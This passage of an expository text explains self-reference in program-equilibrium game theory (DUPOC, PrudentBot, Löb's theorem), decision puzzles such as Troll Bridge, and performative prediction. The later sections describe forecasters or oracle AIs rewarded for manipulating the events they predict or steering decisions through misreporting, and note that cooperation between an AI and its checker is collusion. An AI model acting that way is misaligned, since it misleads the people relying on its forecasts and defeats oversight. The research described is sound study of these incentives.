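Critch and colleagues put this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, giving them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% predicted that the searches would run out and that both programs would defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists who had earlier tried the question without hints, including Critch, got it wrong at first. A few predicted cooperation, but for the invalid reason that cooperating would be better for both programs.

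For large enough k, both programs cooperate. The 95% figure is rough, because the survey was informal and people who have just discussed a question don't answer it independently. Still, few failures of intuition about self-reference have been counted at all, and the people surveyed here had the right training and time to think.

Critch and colleagues describe three lines of thought that mislead people about two CUPODs. The equivalent lines of thought about DUPOC are just as tempting.

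**Looking for a smaller case.** Working upwards from a small search limit doesn't show what two DUPOCs will do. With a tiny limit they find no proof and defect, but DUPOC(k) bases its choice on its own search, which doesn't depend on what DUPOC(k − 1) does. People who notice this tend to decide that the question is intractable, so that no short proof could settle it and the programs must defect by default. The last step is a mistake, because a proof may exist even if one method of finding it fails.

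**Finding two consistent stories.** If there is a short proof that the programs cooperate, they find it and cooperate, which makes the proof correct. If there isn't one, they find nothing and defect, which is also consistent. People see no reason to prefer either story, so they again conclude that there is no proof. But whether a proof of at most k characters exists is a fact about a finite list of texts, settled before either program runs. Only one of the stories can be true, and being unable to see immediately which one is no reason to choose the second.

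**Expecting a stack overflow.** The most common of the three mistakes is to assume that a proof about the other program's search must contain whatever that search finds. Proving that the other program cooperates would then require proving that it finds a proof that the first program cooperates, which would require proving that the first finds a proof about the other, and so on, making the proof infinitely long. The argument that no program can print itself makes the same mistake about a program and its own text. In fact, a finite proof and a finite program that prints itself are both possible.

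### Why DUPOCs cooperate and CUPODs defect

It is easiest to start without the limit k, and to let the programs look for proofs of any length in Peano Arithmetic. Let *c* be the sentence "DUPOC cooperates with its copy". The program cooperates exactly when PA proves *c*, and PA can establish this from the source code, so PA proves

*c* ↔ □*c*.

So *c* is a Henkin sentence, and PA proves it by Löb's theorem. Both searches therefore find a proof, and both programs cooperate. The story in which a proof exists is true, even though the other story looked equally consistent.

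The two programs don't have to be copies. Suppose different people wrote them, perhaps in different languages. Let *a* be the sentence "the first program cooperates" and *b* the sentence "the second program cooperates". Barasz and colleagues, who credit the original result to Vladimir Slepnev, give this argument.

1. □*b* → *a* and □*a* → *b*. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
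2. □(*a* and *b*) → □*a* and □*b*. A proof that both cooperate gives a proof about each.
3. □(*a* and *b*) → (*a* and *b*), from lines 1 and 2.
4. *a* and *b*, by Löb's theorem.

The same argument can also prove defection. Let *d* be the sentence "CUPOD defects against its copy". CUPOD defects exactly when it finds a proof of *d*, so PA proves *d* ↔ □*d*. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *d*, and two CUPODs defect. The outcome depends on which action the program takes when its search succeeds, not on whether cooperation is good.

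Many readers expect the reverse, because CUPOD looks like the nicer design. It cooperates by default and defects only after proving that its opponent defects, so it never takes advantage of a cooperator. DUPOC does take advantage of cooperators if it can't prove that they cooperate. The table gives the points that DUPOC and CUPOD earn when k is large. CooperateBot is the program that always cooperates.

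| | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against DUPOC | against CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DUPOC earns** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **CUPOD earns** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

DUPOC never gets 0, whatever its opponent or the value of k. It cooperates only if it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates, and if the proof system is sound, the opponent does cooperate. So no opponent can get 3 against DUPOC, and a program that gets 2 by cooperating with it can't do better by switching.

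Critch argues that no outcome exists in which one of two DUPOCs does better by defecting at the last moment, because a program that does this is a different program with different source code, and there is no sound proof that it cooperates. Intuition may still suggest otherwise because the two might be running in separate rooms, and by the time one prints its answer, the other has already found its proof and can't be affected by that answer.

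The match between DUPOC and CUPOD was open until recently. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD, which suggests an argument from symmetry, but Critch and colleagues pointed out that the swap doesn't extend to the proof checker inside the program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by using a proof system that treats the two actions alike. The system is PA with two extra symbols for the actions and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. These are the same statement with the actions exchanged, so the searches both succeed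 or both fail. They can't both succeed, because CUPOD would then defect despite a sound proof that it cooperates. So both searches fail, and for every k, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates.

### Proofs of limited length

A program that looks for proofs of any length may never stop, so a runnable DUPOC needs the length limit k. With this limit, Löb's theorem doesn't automatically apply, because it guarantees that a proof exists but the proof might be longer than k. Raising k may not solve this, since it changes the programs and hence the sentence they need to prove.

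□ₖφ stands for the sentence "φ has a proof of at most k symbols". The bounded version of Löb's theorem is about a formula φ[k] that mentions the limit k, such as "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". Duclaux and colleagues prove it for S in the following form.

*Suppose that, for some number k₁, S proves that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] for every k greater than k₁. Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k greater than k₂, φ[k] has a proof in S of at most k symbols.*

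DUPOC meets the condition because S can prove from DUPOC's code that, for every k, a proof of at most k symbols makes it cooperate. Both searches therefore succeed when k is large enough.

The proof fits within the limit because its length hardly grows with k. S can prove, in a fixed number of steps, that DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy for every k above some number. Proving the case of one particular k takes only a few more lines containing that number, and even a billion can be written in 30 binary digits. As k grows, the limit therefore soon exceeds the proof's length.

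Limits on proof length also make it harder for a system to check its own proofs. When φ has a proof of a given length, S can prove that such a proof exists, but this second proof may be much longer. Critch and colleagues assumed that its length grows in proportion to the first. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for S, a polynomial of degree 16, and show that it is enough because the argument needs it only for proofs far shorter than k. Critch published the first theorem of this kind in 2016. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, reports that an AI model found a gap in its proof and that Critch corrected the hypothesis in July 2026.

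None of these proofs calculates k₂. Levine lists it as an open problem to find how large k must be for two DUPOCs to cooperate, even for one specific proof system. A limit of a billion characters is not guaranteed to be enough.

Critch also proved that cooperation extends well beyond exact copies. Roughly, any two programs cooperate if each is sure to cooperate when it finds a short enough proof that the other cooperates, provided that both limits on proof length are large and that each program allows longer proofs for longer opponents. The limits needn't be equal. The opponent's code must be clear enough to permit a short proof, so DUPOC won't cooperate with a program that always cooperates but whose code is too tangled for such a proof.

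### PrudentBot

DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues disagree with people who consider this a virtue, because many things "cooperate" regardless of how we treat them. For example, a person with a cold could say the virus is "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return.

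DUPOC can't avoid cooperating with CooperateBot by examining its opponent's move against it more closely. Barasz and colleagues prove that no program that decides only by what is provable about its opponent's move against it can provably cooperate with DUPOC and still defect against CooperateBot. If the program provably cooperates with DUPOC, then DUPOC provably cooperates in return. CooperateBot provably cooperates too, so the program has no basis for treating the two differently. It has to check how its opponent plays against a third program, as their PrudentBot does with DefectBot.

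```
PrudentBot, reading an opponent X:
    if PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot
        and PA+Con proves that X defects against DefectBot: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

PA+Con is PA plus an axiom stating that PA is consistent. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot and so fails the second check. PrudentBot is never exploited, for the same reason that DUPOC never is. It cooperates with DUPOC and with itself, but only because the second check uses PA+Con instead of PA.

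To see why, suppose PrudentBot's opponent is DUPOC. PrudentBot has to confirm that DUPOC defects against DefectBot, which DUPOC does because there is no PA proof that DefectBot cooperates. Although it is obvious that no such proof exists, PA can't prove it, because proving that any sentence is unprovable would also prove PA's consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. PA+Con has a short proof.

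1. PA proves that DefectBot defects.
2. If PA also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent.
3. PA is consistent, by the extra axiom, so it doesn't prove that DefectBot cooperates.
4. So DUPOC finds no proof, and defects against DefectBot.

Once the second check has passed, PrudentBot and DUPOC each cooperate if they can prove the other does, and Löb's theorem applies as before. A PrudentBot that used plain PA for both checks would defect against its own copy.

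PrudentBots with unlimited proof searches provably cooperate with each other, but nobody knows whether they still do when proof length is limited. Critch and colleagues asked for a PrudentBot with bounded searches, and Duclaux and colleagues wrote one that does both checks in S with the limit k. This PrudentBot has to prove that another program's search fails, and a proof that a search up to length k fails may itself need more than k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show that it can cooperate with DUPOC or with itself only if S can prove, in about k symbols, that S has no contradiction of about k symbols, and nobody knows whether S can prove this.

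### Payor's lemma

Critch and colleagues admit that the explanation by Löb's theorem isn't very satisfying. Its proof depends on a sentence that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate", and it is hard to say what that has to do with the programs. James Payor found a similar result whose proof needs no self-referential sentence of this kind. Payor's lemma states that

*if PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.*

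The proof uses only two of the facts behind Löb's theorem. If PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable (Fact 1). A proof of an implication and a proof of its first half combine to give a proof of its second half (Fact 2). PA proves each of these lines.

1. x → (□x → x), because if x holds, it holds under any condition.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by Facts 1 and 2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the assumption.
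4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by Fact 1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

*Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads x as "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the limited sense that it cooperates if it can verify that it will. The assumption in line 3 is that the group cooperates once it has verified that it is trustworthy. It follows that the group is trustworthy (line 4), that this is verifiable (line 5), and that everyone cooperates (line 6).

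Payor's lemma gives a shorter route to cooperation, but for programs with a different rule. In a match between two DUPOCs, line 4 is true by design but line 3 isn't, and getting from line 4 to line 6 without line 3 requires Löb's theorem. To use the lemma, a designer has to write programs that cooperate when they find a proof of □x → x. This seems to require less than a proof of x, but programs that search without limit in PA are no easier to exploit under this rule, because by Löb's theorem PA proves □x → x only when it proves x. For such programs, the two rules lead to cooperation in the same cases, but the reason is easier to follow with Payor's.

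*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* favors this approach and states the rule as a hypothetical: cooperate if the other program would cooperate in the case where you do. Critch and colleagues had already studied a program with a similar rule, CIMCIC, which cooperates if it finds a proof of "if CIMCIC cooperates, so does the opponent". For large k, two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. For large k, CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other.

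### How much depends on the set-up

Barasz and colleagues say that the two programs can use different proof systems, even ones that contradict each other. Requiring the same system would bring back CliqueBot's weakness in another form. It is enough that both systems contain a common part, such as PA, that is strong enough for the argument from Löb's theorem. For example, a DUPOC that uses PA+Con cooperates with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent.

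These programs need only some shared mathematics to cooperate, but a program is guaranteed against exploitation only if its proof system is sound, which requires its axioms to be true. The second program's system has a false axiom, from which it can prove that PA proves everything. Suppose the opponent cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. PA doesn't prove this, so the opponent always defects. The system with the false axiom nevertheless proves that the opponent cooperates, so the DUPOC that relies on it cooperates and gets nothing.

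A more serious obstacle is that searching through all texts in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With 100 different characters, there are 10²⁰⁰ texts of length 100. Critch and colleagues answer that the theorems don't depend on the order of the search. If the designers put the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate at the top of the list, both programs find it in a fraction of a second.

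That answers the objection for opponents the designers had in mind. Against an unfamiliar program, DUPOC would have to find a proof nobody had prepared, using search heuristics like those in proof assistants. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs written for a proof assistant could finish running and cooperate on an ordinary computer, but they leave open how much the two versions could differ. Duclaux and colleagues got their results by proving what the programs do, because running the searches is impractical.

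Real agents are also uncertain, and Critch and colleagues describe a version of DUPOC for this case. If it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, two of these programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q = 0.95. This allows for uncertainty about what the programs do, but each one still needs a formal proof about its opponent's probability of cooperating. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* replaces provability itself with high probability, but its author later called its framing somewhat confused.

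Today's AI agents are even further away, since they don't act on proofs about each other. Barasz and colleagues considered whether their theorems imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a real Prisoner's Dilemma, and answered "no, not yet". They considered the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of the set-up, followed by the amount of computation. Critch and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the proof of bounded Löb requires only that an agent can represent numbers and computations, derive some beliefs from others, and reason about such derivations and the resources they require. Since any highly general reasoner would benefit from these abilities, Critch and colleagues see some reason to expect the results to apply to one. Their argument makes it plausible that advanced agents could reason like DUPOC, but an agent with these abilities might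 not follow DUPOC's rule, and one that followed CUPOD's rule would use them to arrive at mutual defection.

Critch and colleagues make a similar suggestion about companies and governments that can inspect each other's rules. If two institutions get along mainly because neither understands the other, and each would defect if it could predict that the other will, then transparency could lead both to defect. They recommend that such institutions adopt a policy like DUPOC's before becoming transparent. They argue by analogy and give no example of this mechanism operating between real institutions.

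Real agents usually know something about each other but can't read everything. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program only probabilities for which program its opponent is. A DUPOC adapted to this setting loses its guarantee, because the evidence can point to the wrong program. Their experiments used eight simple programs and varied how much the evidence revealed and how sure a program had to be before it cooperated. At one fairly cautious setting, evidence that removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity led only to mutual defection, while at 48% every simulated population ended up fully cooperative. These are toy programs, so the exact threshold means little for real systems. Duclaux and colleagues also point out that cooperation isn't always desirable, because when one AI system has the job of checking another, cooperation between them is collusion. In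 their experiments, programs were more likely to cooperate the more they knew about each other.

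## Agents that reason about their own choices and predictions

DUPOC chooses by looking for proofs about another program. An agent may also have to reason about its own choice, for example because someone has already predicted that choice, or because the agent's forecast will change the event it predicts.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known puzzle about a predicted choice, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 magazine column that Nozick largely wrote, describes it as follows.

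A being that has correctly predicted many people's choices, including yours, puts $1,000 in box 1. If it predicts that you will take only box 2, it puts $1 million in box 2. If it predicts that you will take both boxes, it leaves box 2 empty. You know all this, and you choose after the being has finished.

| | Box 2 holds $1 million | Box 2 is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **You take only box 2** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
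| **You take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking only box 2 is about expected value.

1. The being has almost certainly predicted your choice correctly.
2. So if you take only box 2, you will almost certainly get $1 million, and if you take both, you will almost certainly get $1,000.
3. You should choose the action with the higher expected payoff, using the probabilities that hold given that action.
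4. So you should take only box 2.

If you care only about how much money you get on average, this argument works as long as the being is right more than 50.05% of the time.

The argument for taking both boxes is about dominance, which means that one action is better than another whatever the situation.

1. The million is already in box 2 or it isn't, and your choice can't change that.
2. If it is there, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more.
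3. If it isn't there, taking both boxes also gets you $1,000 more.
4. If an action is better in every possible situation and doesn't affect which situation you are in, you should take it.
5. So you should take both boxes.

The two sides disagree about whether an action's value as evidence is a reason to take it. Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, described a man who doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of the two died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a tendency to become a scholar. The son would enjoy academic life slightly more than professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because becoming a scholar would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice of career can't change who his father was. But Nozick warned that a case like this doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, and that anyone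 who uses one has to explain why people find Newcomb's problem so much harder.

In his original paper, quoted in Creature and Creator's *Newcomb's Problem*, Nozick wrote that almost everyone finds the answer "perfectly clear and obvious", but that people "divide almost evenly" over what it is. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to Gardner's magazine with a solution, 89 would take only box 2 and 37 would take both. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards taking both. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey (*Survey Results*), 31% of the 1,071 who answered this question favoured taking only box 2, 39% favoured taking both, and the rest gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Specialists are less divided, as *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that of 48 decision theorists, 21% would take one box and 73% would take both.

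Neither side of this disagreement has been refuted. Running the experiment wouldn't settle it, because both sides already agree about what would happen. As Nozick pointed out, people who favour taking both boxes expect to leave with only $1,000. They still think it is the right choice, because they believe box 2 was empty before they chose.

Four of the readers claimed instead that such a predictor is logically impossible. This is false if the chooser is a program, because a predictor can run the chooser's source code and fill box 2 according to the result. This works as long as the chooser finishes running, which rules out one that tries to simulate the predictor in return.

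### How an agent can talk itself into taking $5

MIRI uses the five-and-ten problem to show why agents have trouble reasoning about their own actions. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets, so everyone agrees it should take the $10. But to compare the bills, it has to work out what would happen if it took each one, even though it will take only one.

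Here is a natural design for an agent that knows its own source code and the value of each bill, and reasons in PA.

```
Agent:
    search for a proof that, for some amounts x > y,
        if Agent takes the $5, it gets x, and
        if Agent takes the $10, it gets y
    if the search finds one: take the $5
    otherwise: take the $10
```

This design looks safe because the agent takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. Let φ be the sentence "if Agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if Agent takes the $10, it gets $0".

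1. Suppose PA proves φ.
2. Then the search succeeds, so Agent takes the $5.
3. Agent gets $5, so the first half of φ is true.
4. Agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of φ is true as well. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false.
5. So φ is true. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □φ → φ.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.

The search therefore succeeds, and Agent takes the $5. PA hasn't proved anything false. It also proves "if Agent takes the $10, it gets $10", which doesn't contradict φ because Agent never takes the $10. Limiting the length of the search doesn't help if the limit is large, because the bounded version of Löb's theorem then applies.

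LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* names this mistake. A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen if something were different. A spurious one gives an action a low value that can be proved only because it is self-fulfilling. Agent's designer wanted to know what Agent would get if it took the $10, but the search looks for statements that use the logician's "if". Those are true of any action Agent doesn't take, whatever value they give it, so they don't show what the action would have earned.

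The problem remains when agents use probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes it in agents that use logical induction, in which probabilities are market prices. Suppose such an agent estimates the value of taking the $10 from bets on what it will get if it does. The market cancels these bets if the agent takes the $5. A trader could bet all its wealth to push this estimate below $5. The agent then takes the $5 and the market cancels the misleading bets, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

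### The chicken rule

One repair is to have the agent look for the best payoff it can prove for each action, then take the action with the highest provable payoff. This agent finds a proof that taking the $10 gives $10. It can't find a proof that taking the $5 gives as much, because if it did, it would take the $5 and get only $5, and PA would have proved something false. It therefore takes the $10.

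Another repair, the chicken rule, stops the agent from proving in advance what it won't do. If the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it immediately takes that action. Suppose PA proved that Agent won't take the $10. Agent would then take it, and PA could prove this too by following Agent's code step by step, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, then, it has no such proof. It also has no proof that taking the $10 would give Agent nothing, because PA already proves that taking the $10 gives $10, and the two proofs together would show that Agent doesn't take it.

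Agents that learn from experience can use a similar rule called epsilon exploration, choosing at random with a small probability, ε. Because they sometimes take the $10, the market can't always cancel the trader's misleading bets, and the trader loses money.

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests a more basic change. It argues that an agent shouldn't infer how good an action is from the fact that it chose that action. Most people would agree, but this is hard to turn into a rule that a program can follow, as the next problem shows.

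### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a problem he credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the purely logical version, this means the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA, the system the agent reasons in, is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 if the bridge blows up and 0 for staying put.

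The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays where it is if it can't prove any payoff. Let ψ be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can be formalized in PA.

1. Suppose PA proves ψ.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Staying gives 0, so the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing gives at least that much.
3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and PA can confirm this from its code. So PA is inconsistent.
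4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves ψ, then ψ is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves ψ.

The agent has now proved that crossing would be a disaster, so it doesn't cross. Demski criticizes the agent for being sure that the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be uncertain about what would happen. Demski doesn't object to the decision itself, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent, and therefore can't prove that the bridge is safe.

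An agent that weighs risks ought to do better. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to whatever is provable and normally takes the action with the higher expected payoff, staying where it is if the payoffs are equal. It also follows a version of the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it is certain that it won't. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

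1. Suppose it is provable that crossing gives −10.
2. Then the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, so crossing does give −10.

Löb's theorem makes it provable that crossing gives −10, so the agent refuses to cross. The size of the possible loss doesn't matter. The agent would still refuse if an explosion took away only a millionth of a point and a safe crossing earned it 10, no matter how unlikely it thought an explosion was.

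Letting the agent learn by trying doesn't help either if the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that an agent based on logical induction might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it found the argument from Löb's theorem and stopped. Systems that learn only from rewards, without reasoning about proofs, don't have this problem. Such a system keeps crossing if it starts out optimistic enough about the bridge.

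### Is the agent at the bridge making a mistake?

In the discussion of Demski's post, several people defended the agent. One restated its reasoning in a way that sounds sensible: If I cross, I must have proved that crossing was a good idea. That means I proved my own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. So the bridge would blow up, and I shouldn't cross.

Demski replied with an example from chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger would force checkmate in four moves, but rejects the move, reasoning that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the remaining moves. The commenter answered that players whose skill varies from day to day can reasonably treat a strange move as evidence about how well they will play the next ones. Demski accepted this but defended the narrower claim that rejecting the move is a mistake if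 the player thinks it is bad only because they expect to play badly afterward, and expects to play badly only because the move is bad.

Demski also conceded that the proof-based agent might not be reasoning in this circular way, since it refuses any risk it can't rule out. The objection is much stronger for the probabilistic agent, which could have taken a calculated risk and crossed. Only the argument itself supports that agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up.

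Another commenter thought that the agent's conclusion was right for an observer but not for the agent itself. A person who has read the agent's code and sees it start to cross should conclude that its reasoning is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the agent is deciding what to do, so it should consider only what crossing would cause. Instead, like the son who gives up an academic career, it avoids an action because of what the action would reveal. This is the same dispute as in Newcomb's problem, although the agent at the bridge also gives up 10 points that it could have had.

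Another objection is that the troll is unfair because it can punish any kind of reasoning it likes. One commenter showed that if a "dumb reason" means crossing despite a proof that crossing is bad, almost any agent fails. Demski agreed that this definition would beg the question, and proposed that the troll punish only reasoning that the decision theory's own supporters would call bad. Some supporters of the proof-based agent still reject the test because they say the agent's reasoning isn't bad. The proofs show what these agents do, but not whether every version of their reasoning is mistaken.

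The simplest repairs don't work. If the designer changes what the agent does when the two actions look equally good, the troll can change its rule to match. Dropping the chicken rule blocks the argument about the bridge but allows spurious proofs again, which Demski considers much more common. Troll Bridge was originally a counterexample to some researchers' proposal to evaluate hypothetical actions by the lengths of proofs. Demski thinks someone may still find a better account of what would happen if an agent acted differently, or the problem may be too hard, so that we have to accept agents that fail it.

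### Forecasts that change what they predict

If a newspaper announces that a bank will probably fail, worried customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. A forecast that influences what it predicts is called performative. An accurate performative forecast may seem impossible, because announcing any probability changes the probability, but one exists as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the true chance. The true chance can't be below 0% when the forecaster announces 0%, or above 100% when the forecaster announces 100%, so the announced and true chances must be equal for some forecast from 0% to 100%. That forecast is called a fixed point, and it remains accurate after everyone has read it.

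The harder problem is getting a forecaster to announce it. People who pay for forecasts often use a scoring rule, a formula that gives the forecaster a score based on the announced probability and on what happens. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can't expect a better score than they get by announcing what they believe. A common proper rule uses squared error, where lower is better. A forecaster who announces p has an error of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the expected error is

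(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast can't influence q, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, and does best by announcing p = q.

Now suppose that the event's chance is 0.2 + 0.7p when the forecaster announces p.

| Announced chance | True chance | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
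|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The only accurate announcement is 2/3, and it has the highest expected error in the table. Announcing that the event is certain scores best, although its true chance is then only 0.9. This slightly inaccurate forecast makes the event much more predictable, and the scoring rule rewards both accuracy and predictability. Even announcing that the event is impossible scores better than the accurate forecast.

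The theorem about proper scoring rules is still correct, because it assumes that the forecast does not influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. It is a mistake to expect the same guarantee when the assumption is false. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that proper rules can then reward a forecaster for manipulating the world.

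### How general is the problem?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that the example isn't a special case. They were interested in oracle AIs, proposed systems that would make predictions without pursuing goals of their own. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public, so the honest forecasts are the fixed points.

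A scoring rule is strictly proper if any inaccurate report lowers the expected score when forecasts have no influence. For every such rule, they found situations in which there is exactly one honest forecast but another forecast scores better. This happens even when a change in the forecast causes a smaller change in the true chance. They also found that if the influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no honest forecast is optimal, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. An honest forecast could be optimal only if the forecaster's incentives cancelled out exactly at the fixed point.

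Weaker influence does limit the error. With two outcomes and squared-error scoring, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most half the amount that the forecast could change that chance. In the example, the true chance rises by 0.7 as the forecast goes from 0 to 1, so the error can't exceed 0.35. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with a randomly chosen influence each time. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The influences were all linear, so this figure is only a rough guide to the error in practice.

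There can also be several honest forecasts. In one of their examples, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run is accurate if it is 10%, 60% or 90%. Under squared error, 10% and 90% have the same expected score, and both beat 60%. A forecaster that cared only about its score would have no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though the bank would probably survive if it forecast 10% and fail if it forecast 90%.

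### Changing the rule or the forecaster

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an event has two possible outcomes and we know a limit on how strongly the forecast influences it, we can design a proper scoring rule whose best-scoring forecasts are as close to honest as we like. They also prove that any rule with this guarantee must make the stakes for accuracy vary enormously with the probability being forecast. For example, the rule might have to offer a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and an AI trained with it might be much worse at forecasting chances near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors, even if we know the limit on the forecast's influence.

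Their other remedies keep an ordinary scoring rule but change how the forecaster chooses. The forecaster treats the current chance of the event as given and picks the best forecast for it, ignoring the new forecast's effect on the event. It then repeats this with the new chance. In the example, a forecaster that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.55, 0.585 and then 0.61, approaching 2/3. Some methods for training AI models work similarly. A prediction market with many small traders also gives nearly honest forecasts, because no single trader has enough influence on the price to profit from changing the event.

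A forecaster of this kind doesn't try to steer the event, but its forecast still affects it. If there are several honest forecasts, the starting point can determine which one the forecaster reaches, so it might settle on the one that ruins the bank. Earlier researchers suggested avoiding this influence by asking an oracle what would happen in a world where nobody could read its answer. That works only if people want to know about such a world, but newspaper readers want to know what will happen in the world they live in.

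*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses competition to solve a related problem. A decision maker asks what would happen under each possible action, then takes the best one. A lone forecaster might misreport to steer the decision towards an action whose results are easy to predict. The paper's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete in a zero-sum game, in which one can gain only what the others lose. An easily predicted result helps all the forecasters, so steering the decision towards it gives none of them an advantage. The paper proves that zero-sum competition, and no other kind, removes the incentive to influence which action the decision maker takes. In toy experiments, models trained this way didn't learn to influence outcomes, even when the environment rewarded it. The same training also removed this behaviour from models that already had it, faster and more completely than taking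 away the reward did.

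## Why people misjudge self-reference

Nearly all the wrong predictions about self-printing programs, provability, compilers, DUPOCs and forecasts come from five kinds of mistakes in reasoning.

| Mistake | What the person does | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling the loop | replaces a thing that refers to itself with an endless series of nested copies, and concludes that it can't exist or can't finish | the belief that no program can print its own text |
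| Mixing levels | treats "the system proves φ" as if it were φ, or a fact about the system as if it were one of its theorems | the expectation that PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" for every φ |
| Miscounting solutions | assumes without checking that a circular condition has no solution, or exactly one | the belief that a published forecast of a bank run can't be accurate, when 10%, 60% and 90% may all be |
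| Freezing a moving part | holds fixed something that the reasoning or its result changes | relying on a proper scoring rule when the forecast influences the event |
| Inspecting one layer | takes an inspection of one part of a system for an inspection of the whole | the belief that a compiler with clean source code must be clean |

One wrong prediction can involve several of these mistakes. People who expect two DUPOCs to defect may have unrolled the loop, or they may have miscounted by choosing the wrong one of two consistent outcomes. Frege counted too many solutions, whereas people who think an accurate public forecast is impossible count too few. His Basic Law V gave every condition exactly one class, but Russell's condition has none.

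People fall into these habits because they usually give the right answer. Two programs that simulate each other run forever. In a sound system, everything provable is true. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, and source code normally describes what the computer runs. People go wrong when they apply a habit where the condition that made it reliable no longer holds.

The table sorts arguments by the step that fails. Logic is enough to identify that step, but not to explain why people find it so natural. Psychologists and economists have studied some related tasks, most of them much easier than predicting what two DUPOCs do.

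### Knights and knaves

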